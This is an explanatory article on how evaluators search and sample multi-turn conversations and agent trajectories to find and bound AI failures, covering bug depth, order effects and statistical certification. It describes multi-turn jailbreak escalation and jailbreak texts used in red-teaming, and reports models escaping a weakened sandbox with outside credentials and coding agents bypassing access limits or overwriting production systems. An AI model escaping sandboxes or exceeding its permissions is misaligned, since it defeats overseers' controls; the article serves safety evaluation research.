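# Search and coverage strategies for testing AI conversations and action sequences

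## Why is it impossible to test every conversation or action sequence?

Evaluators test an AI system by running it on inputs they choose and checking what it does. If the system answers one question and stops, a test is one input and one output. But many current systems hold long conversations or work as agents, which are programs where a language model picks a tool, reads the result, and then picks the next. What an agent does at step eight can depend on everything that happened in the first seven steps, so a test has to be a whole sequence of events, and there are vastly more sequences than anyone can run. Search and coverage strategies are methods for deciding which sequences to run and working out what can be inferred from those runs about the rest. Some come from software engineering, where programs that do several things at once pose much the same problem. Others are recent and specific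 to language models.

### An office agent under test

One example is an agent that helps an office worker and has two tools, one for email and one for files. The agent is the *target*, the AI system under test. The *tester* is the person, program or other AI model that chooses the inputs. Here the tester plays the worker who types requests and controls the agent's surroundings, such as which messages arrive in the inbox and whether the file tool returns a document or an error.

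A *trajectory* is one complete run, with its inputs, replies, actions and tool results in order. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory. For example, the office agent might produce a good summary after opening a file it should not have opened, and someone who read only the summary would not know.

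The *judge* decides whether a trajectory contains a failure. It can be a simple rule, such as checking whether a salary figure appeared in an outgoing email. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defines the judge as a function that gives each reply a 1 or a 0, and a conversation fails if any reply gets a 1. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a tool for auditing language models, the judge is itself a model, and it scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions. Huo and colleagues point out that judging AI conversations and action sequences is harder than judging ordinary software, because the same request can have several equally acceptable answers. The judge also limits every search strategy, since a failure it misses counts as a clean run.

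### How fast the trajectories multiply

Suppose the tester has a menu of 20 actions. One is to ask for a summary of the inbox, another is to deliver a new message, another is to make the file tool fail. A test lasts 10 steps, and the tester may use any action at any step. There are 20 choices for the first step, 20 for the second after each of those, and so on:

20 × 20 × … × 20 = 20^10 = 10,240,000,000,000

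If each script of ten actions leads to exactly one trajectory, there are about 10^13 trajectories. Running them all at one per second would take about 325,000 years.

The number of distinct continuations at each step is the *branching factor* (here 20), and the number of steps is the *horizon* (here 10). The number of possible sequences grows faster with an added step than with an added action. A twenty-first action would raise the total by 63%, while an eleventh step would multiply it by 20. Ten steps is short by current standards. According to Huo and colleagues, agents that resolve issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps. With 20 possible actions at each step, 40 steps allow about 10^52 sequences.

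The number of possible plain conversations grows the same way. Wang and colleagues imagine a benchmark of 20 conversations with five user messages each, or 100 messages in total. Freely recombining those messages could produce up to 100^5, or ten billion, five-message conversations.

All of these counts are too low because they assume a fixed menu of inputs and a predictable target. Real users type free text. They can word "Send the notes to the client" in countless ways, and the target may react differently to each, so the menu of 20 was a drastic simplification. The target's replies are also partly random, because a language model usually picks its words by chance from a set of likely ones. The same ten inputs can therefore produce different trajectories on different runs, and running all 10^13 scripts once each would still miss most of what could happen. Huo and colleagues compare this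 to "flaky" tests in conventional software, which pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the program. Tools add more variation, since their results can be noisy, incomplete or unexpected.

These sources of variation compound. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) stresses that later turns depend on the history of the interaction. An odd reply at step two therefore changes what every later input means. A script that exposes a failure in one model may miss the corresponding failure in another.

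A test campaign is limited by its *test budget*, the total number of runs, steps or tokens it may use. *ASEval* (2026), a security test suite for agents, contains 2,254 conversations averaging 3.46 turns. Petri comes with just over 170 built-in scenario descriptions, each of which can run for up to 30 turns, and Meridian Labs warns that running the full set typically takes a few hours and incurs non-trivial model fees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a much larger campaign. For each model under study, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. In each session, an investigator model probed the target and a separate judge model scored the result.

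If each of those 4,100 sessions were one run of the office agent, they would cover one trajectory in every 2.5 billion. A session can contain dozens of separate conversations, but even counting each one, the share covered would be tiny. Anthropic states that "full coverage is impossible" and lists very long trajectories among the audit's blind spots. It also says that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well, and regards this as an inherent limit of behavioral testing.

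### Why some failures turn up anyway

The size of the space would be hopeless if each failure sat in a single trajectory. Most known software failures of this kind do not, and the office agent can show why. Let three of the 20 actions be these requests:

- A: open the salary spreadsheet and work out the average.
- B: add a write-up of the session so far to the notes file.
- C: email the notes file to a client.

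In the order A, B, C, the salary figures enter the session, are included in the notes, and then leave the company. In the order B, A, C, the client gets harmless notes because the agent wrote them before it had seen any salaries. This is an *order-dependent failure*, meaning one that occurs when certain events happen in one order but not in another. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the target makes this mistake whenever the three requests come in the order A, B, C, regardless of what, if anything, comes between them, and that none of the other 17 actions causes or prevents the leak.

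The *bug depth* of a failure is the smallest number of events that must occur in a particular order for the failure to appear. The leak has a depth of 3, so the other seven steps of the test can be anything. About 118 billion of the 10^13 scripts, a little over 1%, therefore trigger the leak, and a tester needs to find only one of them.

The general argument is due to Chistikov, Majumdar and Niksic (2016), in *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs*. If n events each happen once, they can happen in up to n! orders. But a tester who cares only about failures of depth d can pick every possible selection of d events in every order, and run one test for each. The number of such tests is

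(n choose d) × d! ≤ n^d

Twenty events can occur in 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, different orders, but they form only 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples. Covering every triple takes fewer than 6,840 tests because each test can cover many triples. For example, a run of the office agent with ten different actions covers 120.

A second route to the same conclusion uses chance. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, studied programs with several threads, which are streams of instructions that run side by side and can interleave differently on every run. With n threads and k steps there are roughly n^k possible interleavings. If an adversary made exactly one of them faulty, no random method could be sure of finding it with a probability above 1/n^k per run. Real bugs, they observed, usually involve a few instructions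 in a few threads. Their scheduler gives each thread a random priority, always runs the highest-priority thread that is able to proceed, and lowers the priority of the running thread at a few randomly chosen steps. It finds a bug of depth d with a probability of at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1))

in each run. For two threads and 1,000 steps there are about 10^301 interleavings, yet a bug of depth 2 turns up with a probability of at least 1 in 2,000. (Depth in this formula counts ordering constraints instead of events. The salary leak needs A before B and B before C, which makes two constraints and three events.)

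The approach works well on real software. *Fray* (2025) reports that its platform for testing concurrent programs on the Java virtual machine exposed 46 of 53 known bugs with at most ten minutes of search per program. The developers set the depth to 3 because earlier work had found that value the most effective. However, low depth is a pattern seen in the bugs programmers tend to write, and AI systems may not fail in equally shallow ways. Burckhardt and colleagues also took the program's inputs as given and searched only over the order of execution. A tester of the office agent must first choose the right requests to include in the search.

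A *state abstraction* is a rule that makes a large space easier to search by treating many different trajectories as the same state, so that a tester can count the states. For the office agent, one rule could record only which actions have occurred and ignore their order and repetition. That would reduce 10^13 scripts to about 617,000 sets of actions. However, it would also put A, B, C and C, B, A in the same state, hiding the difference in order that determines whether the salaries leak. A better rule would record whether salary figures have reached the session, the notes file or the outgoing mail, but a tester would think of that rule only if they already suspected the leak.

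An *intermediate signal* is a score that shows whether a partial trajectory is getting closer to a failure. For example, a tester who can see at step six that salary figures are in the notes file knows that the run is worth continuing. If the judge checks only outgoing mail, the tester can't distinguish this run from thousands of uneventful ones until it fails.

### Three aims of testing

How to allocate tests depends on the campaign's purpose. A developer who wants to repair a system needs only one failure to start. The tester can therefore follow any promising lead and stop at the first failure, however unusual the conversation that produced it. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* found that methods that interact with the target during the search need the fewest queries to find a specific behavior.

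Estimating how often failures occur is a different task from finding them. The tester must first specify the population of trajectories the rate refers to, then sample from it without favoring suspicious ones. Wang and colleagues argue that, in a large enough space, some catastrophic conversation exists for any language model, so the existence of one cannot distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one. They therefore define risk as the probability that a conversation drawn at random from a stated distribution contains a failure. A tester who steers toward trouble will see a higher share of failures, so that share is a poor estimate of the rate in the stated population. Meridian Labs has separate tools for the two tasks. Petri explores a range of behaviors, and its companion, Petri Bloom, is for measuring a single behavior reproducibly.

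Testers sometimes want to show that their tests have exercised a defined set of situations, such as every tool error or all 6,840 ordered triples of actions. A *coverage criterion* is the list of these items, together with the share exercised so far. Exercising every item doesn't show how often each situation arises, because a daily situation and a once-a-decade one each count as one item. There is also no agreement on what the list should contain. Huo and colleagues report that agent tests have no widely accepted standard of adequacy, and that practitioners rely on project-specific judgment.

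Large campaigns often mix the aims. Anthropic's audit starts from a broad list of scenarios, has an investigator model search within each one, and averages the judge's scores across all the scenarios. Anthropic therefore cautions that the absolute scores on some dimensions reflect the choice of scenarios, and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

### The chance of at least one hit

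For the aim of finding a failure, one formula does much of the work. Let p be the probability that a single run contains the failure. The run misses it with probability 1 − p. If N runs are independent and each has the same p, they all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table applies this to three values of N, taken from the sizes of Petri's built-in set, *ASEval* and Anthropic's audit. Those campaigns did not consist of independent runs with equal odds, so the figures show only what budgets of that size could achieve under ideal conditions.

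| Failure probability per run (p) | 170 runs | 2,254 runs | 4,100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 90% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

More runs help only slowly when p, the chance that a single run exposes the failure, is small. It is often more efficient to raise p, which depends on how the tester chooses trajectories as well as on the target. Burckhardt and colleagues describe a program with two threads in which a bug appears only if the first thread finishes all its steps before the second one starts. If the first thread has 22 steps, a scheduler that picks either thread with equal probability at each step will produce that order about once in 4.2 million runs. Their scheduler, which chooses at the outset which thread has priority, finds the same bug in half of all runs.

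Readers need to take the same care with published failure rates for AI systems. Anthropic tested several models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping from it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios. When Anthropic monitored its own internal traffic, it found Fable 5.1, which has identical weights, circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. The two figures count somewhat different behaviors, one per scenario and the other per completion, so their ratio is meaningless. But most of the scenarios gave the model no legitimate way to finish its task, which is rare in ordinary office work.

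## Does the order of events decide whether an AI system fails?

The office agent example assumes that the salary leak depends on order. Before spending a budget on testing different orderings, a tester needs some idea of whether real AI systems fail this way. Long interactions do go wrong more often than single requests. In Cisco's tests of commercial models, attempts to obtain forbidden content from GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time in a single message and 24.68% of the time over several turns. For the Claude models, the rates rose from 2–4% to 11–16%. But a conversation differs from a single message in content and length as well as in the order of events, so Cisco's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

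### Telling content, length and order apart

A failure might be explained by the content of the history, its length or the order of its events. If content matters, the failure occurs because a particular message or tool result is somewhere in the history, so the office agent leaks the salaries whenever a session includes requests A, B and C, in any order. If length matters, any long history makes the target less reliable, so the agent makes mistakes at step 40 that it would not make at step 4. If order matters, the same events cause a failure in one sequence but not in another, so the agent leaks the salaries only when A comes before B and B comes before C.

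A tester can separate the effects of content, length and order by keeping the final request fixed and changing one property of the earlier messages. To test content, they replace an earlier message and keep the number and positions of the messages the same. To test length, they add or remove neutral turns. To test order, they send the same earlier messages in a different sequence. Each version needs many runs because the target's replies are partly random.

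If a tester checks whether order matters by resending the messages in a new order, the target writes new replies, so the content of the history changes too. The tester can instead rearrange a finished transcript, keeping each reply with its message, but the target then receives a conversation that never took place and may not make sense. Reordering also changes which message comes just before the final request, so an apparent effect of order may be an effect of recency.

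Order can matter for two reasons. In the salary leak, it changes the facts, because it determines whether the notes file contains salaries. In a conversation without tools, the earlier messages can be the same in every order, but their order changes how the target responds to them. The experiments that rearrange histories are all of this second type.

### Experiments that rearrange the history

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, introduces a test framework called STAR. The framework was used to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3, all from 2024. A model failed if it fully carried out a request it should have refused, as judged by GPT-4o. In conversations of up to seven turns, the models failed on 74% to 96% of the test requests,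 depending on the model.

To find out whether the history caused these failures, Li and colleagues kept the final request and altered what preceded it. They shuffled the earlier scenes three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. In other versions they cut each scene to 30% or 50% of its text, kept only the last one or two scenes, or inserted a refusal. They report that shuffling "substantially reduces compliance", although the text of each scene stayed the same. They show the size of the drop only in a chart and give no figure in the text. In a separate test on the smaller Llama model, removing the entire history lowered the failure rate by 25.5 percentage points, from 94% on the same set of requests, so roughly two requests in three still led to a failure.

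Among the other alterations, keeping the last two scenes produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, which length alone would not predict. Inserting a refusal lowered compliance wherever it was placed, most of all when it came late or replaced the opening scene. These refusals changed the conversation's content, so content mattered too, although Li and colleagues conclude that failure depends on the conversation's path and not on its content. Another possible explanation for the shuffling result is that the scenes tell a continuous story, which may be less convincing when scrambled. Three shuffles also can't show which scene had to precede which, since six scenes can be arranged in 720 orders.

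*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, although its main subject is models that keep learning from a user's messages during a conversation. The relevant results here come from its control group of ordinary models, which do not learn in this way. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers prepared 11 messages leading up to it. They sent these in the original order, in random order and in reverse, always followed by the same final request. In another version, they sent the final request 12 times with no lead-up. The table gives the share of final requests that each target fulfilled.

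| Target | Original order | Random order | Reverse order | Final request 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 33% | 10% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 39% | 23% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 9% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Every target failed most often in the original order. Qwen3-8B fulfilled only 1% of the final requests with no history, 10% with the history reversed, and 59% with the history in its original order, so most of the history's effect on this model came from its order. With 100 requests per target, the gap between 15% and 9% for Llama could be chance, but the gaps between original and reverse order are too large to be chance.

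These targets are small open models, and they generated new replies for each order. In the reversed version, the target receives the most objectionable message first. If it refuses, the refusal stays in the history, and the insertions in the STAR experiment suggest that one refusal makes the next more likely. Part of the order effect may therefore come from the replies each order produces. This makes no practical difference to a tester who controls only the inputs.

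*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a different team's systematization of research on multi-turn attacks, compared histories with equal numbers of turns on seven open models from 2023 and 2024. The earlier questions either became steadily more serious or had the same levels of seriousness in random order. Averaged over the seven models, the final success rate was 89% for the ordered histories and 60% for the random ones. The effect varied widely between models. Vicuna-7b's rate was 96% with ordered histories and 24% with random ones, while Mistral's was 100% with both. The comparison is looser than that of Feng and colleagues because it matches the mix of levels instead of reordering one fixed set of questions.

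The pace of the sequence mattered too. *SoK* compared seven schedules that reached the same level in the same number of steps without dropping to a lower level along the way. Final success rates against Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 96%, and the best schedule varied by model.

### How much does accumulated context explain?

A skeptic could reply that accumulated context causes most of the failures and order only adds to them. The *SoK* experiment provides some of the best evidence for this view. A third set of histories, equally long, reused mild questions and never became more serious. Their average success rate was still 77%, against 89% for the ordered histories. The two sets tied on both Vicuna models, but on Llama 3 the mild histories succeeded 46% of the time and the ordered ones 82%.

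But in another comparison by the same team, on four models, extra turns added little unless they contained something useful to the attempt. The team repeated a refused request with small changes of wording, for about as many turns as a gradual approach would take. The average success rate was 27%, compared with 24% for asking once and 73% for the gradual approach.

Accumulated history also harms performance when nobody is attacking the model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models in 100-turn dialogues. Accuracy was around 60% during turns 1 to 5 and around 10% beyond turn 20, but it stayed high when the model received a verified summary of the current state instead of the full dialogue. The drop could come from the content of the history as well as its length, because the full dialogue is longer than the summary and presumably includes the model's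 earlier mistakes.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports a similar decline. Almost all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation, with further declines up to level 101. After 30 to 40 turns, about half or more of the simulated user's messages were safe for much of the conversation, yet the target's replies did not recover, so earlier turns evidently affected the replies too. The paper cautions that accumulated context is not necessarily the only cause.

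Other evidence counts against the idea that length itself causes failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 coding-agent runs, in which the usual correlation between longer runs and failure reversed once they controlled for task difficulty. Hard tasks take more steps and also fail more often, so the raw correlation is weak evidence about the effect of length.

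In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 195 everyday conversations with pictures. In one, a user cuts raw chicken and later asks about preparing tomatoes on the same board, without saying that anyone has washed it. The order matters because tomatoes cut before the chicken would be safe. When the researchers merged all the user's turns into one chronological message, the rate of safe handling changed by between −10.8 and +6.5 percentage points, with no consistent direction, so spreading the information over several turns was not a general problem. When they instead changed the content by removing the pictures, keeping the turns as they were, safe handling fell in all 16 models, by up to 41.4 points.

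Accumulated context thus explains a good deal, more in some models than in others, but it can't explain why Qwen3-8B fulfilled 59% of requests after 11 messages in one order and 10% after the same messages in reverse. None of the three rearrangement experiments included a current frontier model, which weakens the case for order because the size of the effect in such models is unknown.

### What a single turn contributes

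How many events have to be in place is a separate question from whether their order matters. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) approached it by removing one earlier exchange at a time, keeping the final message and generating a new final reply. In conversations that had ended in a failure, 47.1% of the removals prevented it, which is about two of the four earlier exchanges in a five-turn conversation. Some of the prevented failures will be due to chance, because a new reply can differ even when the history is the same.

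In conversations that had ended safely, 94.1% of the removals made no difference. The other 5.9% produced a failure, so the missing exchange had been preventing one. The calculation for the office agent assumed that the 17 unrelated actions did not affect the outcome, and a tester who packs many events into one run to save money relies on the same assumption. If some events prevent failures, a run with many events can hide a failure that a run with fewer would expose.

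He and colleagues also found that the effect of a turn depends on its position. A message that helped an attempt late in a conversation could end the attempt if it came too early. Attempts against Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, while those against gpt-oss-20b rarely did. The evidence on position is weaker than the evidence from removals because it comes from comparing successful and failed conversations rather than from moving a message within one.

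### "Before" or "immediately before"?

An older review of failures in ordinary software found a simpler pattern. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined failure reports that involved sequences of events. According to NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, the failures generally depended on whether one event had occurred at some point before another, not necessarily immediately before. A typical report would describe a failure when device A was connected after device B. NIST gives no percentages, but it cites this pattern as evidence for using test suites that cover every short ordering of events, which a later section describes.

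The events behind such failures do not need to be adjacent, because the program stores a fact, such as "B is connected", that stays true until something changes it. An AI agent's tools work the same way. Once the notes file contains salaries, it will still contain them ten steps later unless someone edits it. The salary leak therefore fits the pattern NIST found.

A language model's response to its own history may not fit NIST's pattern, in which one event only has to happen somewhere before another. In the STAR experiment, the effect of a refusal depended on where in the history it appeared. A tester can reasonably start from NIST's pattern for failures that pass through files, accounts or permissions. But when a failure depends on how the model responds to the conversation, the distance between events may matter too, and a test with the right events in the right order could still miss the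 failure because too much happened in between.

### Nobody seems to have measured bug depth in AI agents

No one appears to have published a measurement of bug depth for AI agents, either for attacks or for failures in ordinary use. Many ordinary failures seem to depend on order. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety incidents among problems that users of AI coding tools had reported on GitHub. They classified 89 as "contextual forgetting", where an agent overrides a constraint from earlier in the session or loses track of the current state of the work. One agent relied on an eight-day-old document and tried to overwrite a working production system. Another 100 involved agents bypassing limits on their access. They classified the incidents by type, cause and severity, but not by how many events had to happen in order.

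Business software has explicit rules about order, such as obtaining a customer's confirmation before changing a booking. In *AgenTest*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived 551 rules for customer service agents, including ordering rules, and found violations of 89 rules with one underlying model and 121 with another. About 60% of the failing runs left no trace in the final state, so a judge that checked only the outcome would have missed them. But these ordering rules concern the agent's own actions. An agent may skip the confirmation whatever order the customer's requests come in, in which case testers don't need to vary that order to find the failure.

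A clearer candidate involves agents that save their state and return to it after an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a restored agent can repeat completed actions, including payments. The failure seems to need three events in order: the system saves its state, the agent pays, and the system restores the saved state. If the payment came before the save, the restored agent would normally have a record of it. The bug would therefore have a depth of 3, but this is one case worked out by hand and doesn't show what depth is typical.

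Measuring bug depth properly would be laborious, because a researcher would have to replay failures with events removed and reordered, many times for each version. *FALAT* (2026) defines the diagnosis of a failed run as the smallest set of steps whose correction would have made the run succeed, a related idea that counts faulty steps rather than ordered events. Reading transcripts is an unreliable way to find the steps that matter. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from intermediate points of failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. For 66% of the steps that AI judges had labeled as the first mistake, that chance did not drop at the labeled step. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step.

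The figures from Feng and colleagues allow a rough guess at how many messages must be in order for a failure to occur. If a failure needed all 11 earlier messages in their exact order, a random shuffle would preserve it about once in 40 million tries. If it needed only three messages in order, one shuffle in six would preserve it, and if it needed two, one in two would. Shuffling kept 56% of the original failure rate for Qwen3-8B, 60% for Llama and 78% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 15% for Gemma. Some failures still occurred when the messages were fully reversed, so they did not depend on order at all, and random variation in the replies makes the other results harder to interpret. The numbers are compatible with failures that depend on the order of a few messages in the first three models and of more messages in Gemma, but they don't establish either. For now, a tester who limits a search to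 three ordered events is relying on experience with conventional software.

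## What can a random sample of conversations show?

The simplest search strategy is to draw conversations at random, run them and count the failures. It makes no assumption about how many events must occur in a particular order to cause a failure. Random sampling is rarely the fastest way to find a failure, but the count lets the tester estimate how often the conversations that weren't run would fail.

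### From a count to an interval

The tester first has to state a distribution, a rule that gives every possible trajectory its chance of selection. For the office agent, a simple rule is to pick each of the ten actions from the menu of 20 with equal probability. The tester could instead base the rule on logs of real use or on an attempt to imitate an attacker. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) calls the rest of the procedure statistical certification. The tester draws N inputs independently from the distribution, runs the target on each, and counts the number of runs, k, in which the behavior of interest occurs. From N and k, the tester computes a range that contains the behavior's true probability with a chosen confidence, usually 95%.

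The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures in N independent runs is

(N choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k)

The upper end of the interval is the largest p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count at or below the observed one. The lower end is the smallest p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count at or above it. A tester who wants only an upper bound can use 5% instead of 2.5%. The formula is exact, so it works for small samples and for counts of zero.

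*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof for the upper bound. The true rate can lie above the bound only if the observed count is one of the unusually low counts that together have a probability of less than 5%, so the method errs in at most 5% of campaigns. The 95% therefore describes how often the method works over many campaigns, not the probability that a particular target is safe.

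### What 300 clean runs establish

With no failures in N runs, the calculation shrinks to one line. The upper bound is the p at which N clean runs in a row have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 300, this gives an upper bound of 0.99%, which the "rule of three" approximates as 3/N. A target that failed in 1% of conversations would have no failures in 300 conversations only 4.9% of the time. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

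Lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 runs without a failure for a bound of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Ranking two models is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time, the tester needs about 3,700 runs per model.

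A clean result is also weaker evidence when the suspected failure is rarer. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, Kaur's formula makes 520 clean runs about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is substantial evidence for that rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so the tester learns almost nothing about which rate is correct.

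All of this assumes that the runs are independent. Test prompts often come from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt well will probably handle others from the same template well too. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 30 groups of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, 300 runs provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur regards this as a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering to get the actual bound. Kaur also warns against counting the messages of an adaptive campaign separately, so if an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, they count as one trial.

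### C3LLM, from graph to interval

Wang and colleagues built a framework called C3LLM to measure risk, which they define as the probability that a randomly drawn conversation contains a failure. Their main experiments cover 68 scenarios from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Of these scenarios, 28 concern chemical and biological harm and 40 concern cybercrime. Each scenario centers on one harmful request and includes a pool of 100 related but milder queries written by language models.

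The queries form a graph. An embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, scores the similarity of each pair, and an edge joins two queries if the score lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower limit separates unrelated queries, and the upper limit separates near-duplicates. A conversation uses five different queries from the pool, so there are about nine billion possible sequences. C3LLM draws from them under several distributions:

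- **Random node:** each query comes from the unused part of the pool with equal probability, whether or not an edge leads to it. In the main experiments, the software also adds a jailbreak text (a passage intended to override safety training) to each query with a probability of 20%.
- **Graph path:** consecutive queries must share an edge, which keeps the conversation coherent. C3LLM builds the path backward from its last query. In one version that can be any query in the pool, and in another it must resemble the harmful request.
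- **Adaptive with rejection:** the path follows edges, but the target's replies change the odds. After an answer, neighbors at least as close to the harmful request get 2.5 times the weight of the others, and after a refusal the weights swap.

The adaptive version still produces a valid sample because every conversation starts afresh under the same fixed rule. C3LLM counts each whole conversation as one unit.

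The team ran 50 conversations for each combination of scenario and distribution, or 13,600 per model, and used GPT-4o to judge whether any reply revealed the harmful content. The table gives the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for cybercrime, where each endpoint is the median over the 40 scenarios.

| Target | Random node, with jailbreak texts | Graph path, any last query | Graph path, last query near the harmful request | Adaptive with rejection |
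|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |

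The paper's headline result, a certified lower bound of over 70%, is the top left entry. In about half of the cybercrime scenarios, at least 72% of the conversations in that distribution would make DeepSeek-R1 fail. On chemical and biological harm, DeepSeek-R1's highest median lower bound was 55%, the same as Mistral Large's. Claude Sonnet 4's median interval in the same category was 0.1% to 10.6% under every distribution. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

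The intervals are wide because 50 is a small sample. Nova Premier had no failures in 50 conversations, which gives an interval of 0.0–7.1%, so even the best result in the table is compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 14. Wang and colleagues chose 50 because the bounds seemed to stabilize around that number, but 200 conversations without a failure would have lowered the upper end to 1.8%. Each model also has 272 intervals, one for each scenario and distribution, and at 95% confidence up to about 14 of them could miss the true rate.

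The interval is also calculated as if the judge's verdicts were correct. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a human on 200 replies. The judge missed 24% of the replies that the human had marked as failures, and 19% of its failure verdicts were false alarms. A larger sample does not reduce errors of this kind.

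Sampling can reveal risk that a fixed set of test conversations understates. Wang and colleagues also ran their queries as fixed conversations, keeping the groups of five in which the language models had written them. For Mistral Large on cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the failure rate of these fixed conversations by more than five percentage points in 38 of 160 cases. For Nova Premier, it never did.

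### The certificate covers one distribution

Claude Sonnet 4's row shows how much the result depends on the choice of distribution. The interval ends at 20.5% with random nodes and jailbreak texts, but starts at 19.5% under the adaptive rule. The model, the judge and the pools of queries are the same in both cases, so neither interval can be treated as the model's overall failure rate.

A distribution can also make a dangerous path so unlikely that no realistic sample is likely to include it. Suppose that one million of the nine billion sequences in a scenario were dangerous. With random nodes, about one conversation in 9,000 would follow such a sequence, and a sample of 50 would miss them all 99.4% of the time. The tester would then report an interval of 0–7.1%, which contains the true rate. Queries outside the pool have a probability of zero, so the certificate doesn't cover them.

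How often the salary leak occurs also depends on how the tester picks actions. If all 20 actions are equally likely, the leak occurs in 1.15% of runs, and 300 runs will probably reveal it. If the salary request makes up only one in 1,000 actions, because most office workers never make it, the leak occurs in about one in 4,000 runs, and a test of 300 runs will miss it 93% of the time. In a payroll department, the rate could be far higher than either figure, even with the same agent and the same flaw.

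Kaur points out that a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use if the failures occur on inputs that real users send constantly but the test almost never includes. Testers therefore need evidence that their test inputs resemble real use. Kaur compared two common safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference is expected because the benchmark prompts were written to provoke harm. They may resemble what attackers send, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this.

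A tester can sample an unlikely region more often and correct the estimate afterward. Importance sampling and splitting, which a later section explains, work this way.

### Why multiplying turn by turn gives weak bounds

Instead of sampling whole conversations, a tester could bound the risk of one turn and multiply. If every turn is safe with a probability of at least 0.99, whatever safe history precedes it, then ten turns are all safe with a probability of at least

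0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

The bound falls to 0.61 after 50 turns and 0.37 after 100. With 0.95 per turn, it falls to 0.60 after ten.

The condition "whatever safe history precedes it" is hard to meet. A 99% success rate on opening messages is no evidence about turn eight, since models respond differently after different histories. To certify that all ten turns of a conversation are safe with probability 0.99, the tester needs to show a per-turn failure rate below about 0.1%, which takes nearly 3,000 clean single-turn tests. Running 300 clean ten-turn conversations gives the same 1% bound directly and uses about as many turns. The single-turn tests would also have to start from the worst possible history, which the tester would first have to find. However, multiplying per-turn success rates supports a stronger kind of claim, because the result holds against an adversary who reads each reply and picks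 the worst next message, whereas a sample describes only the average over its distribution.

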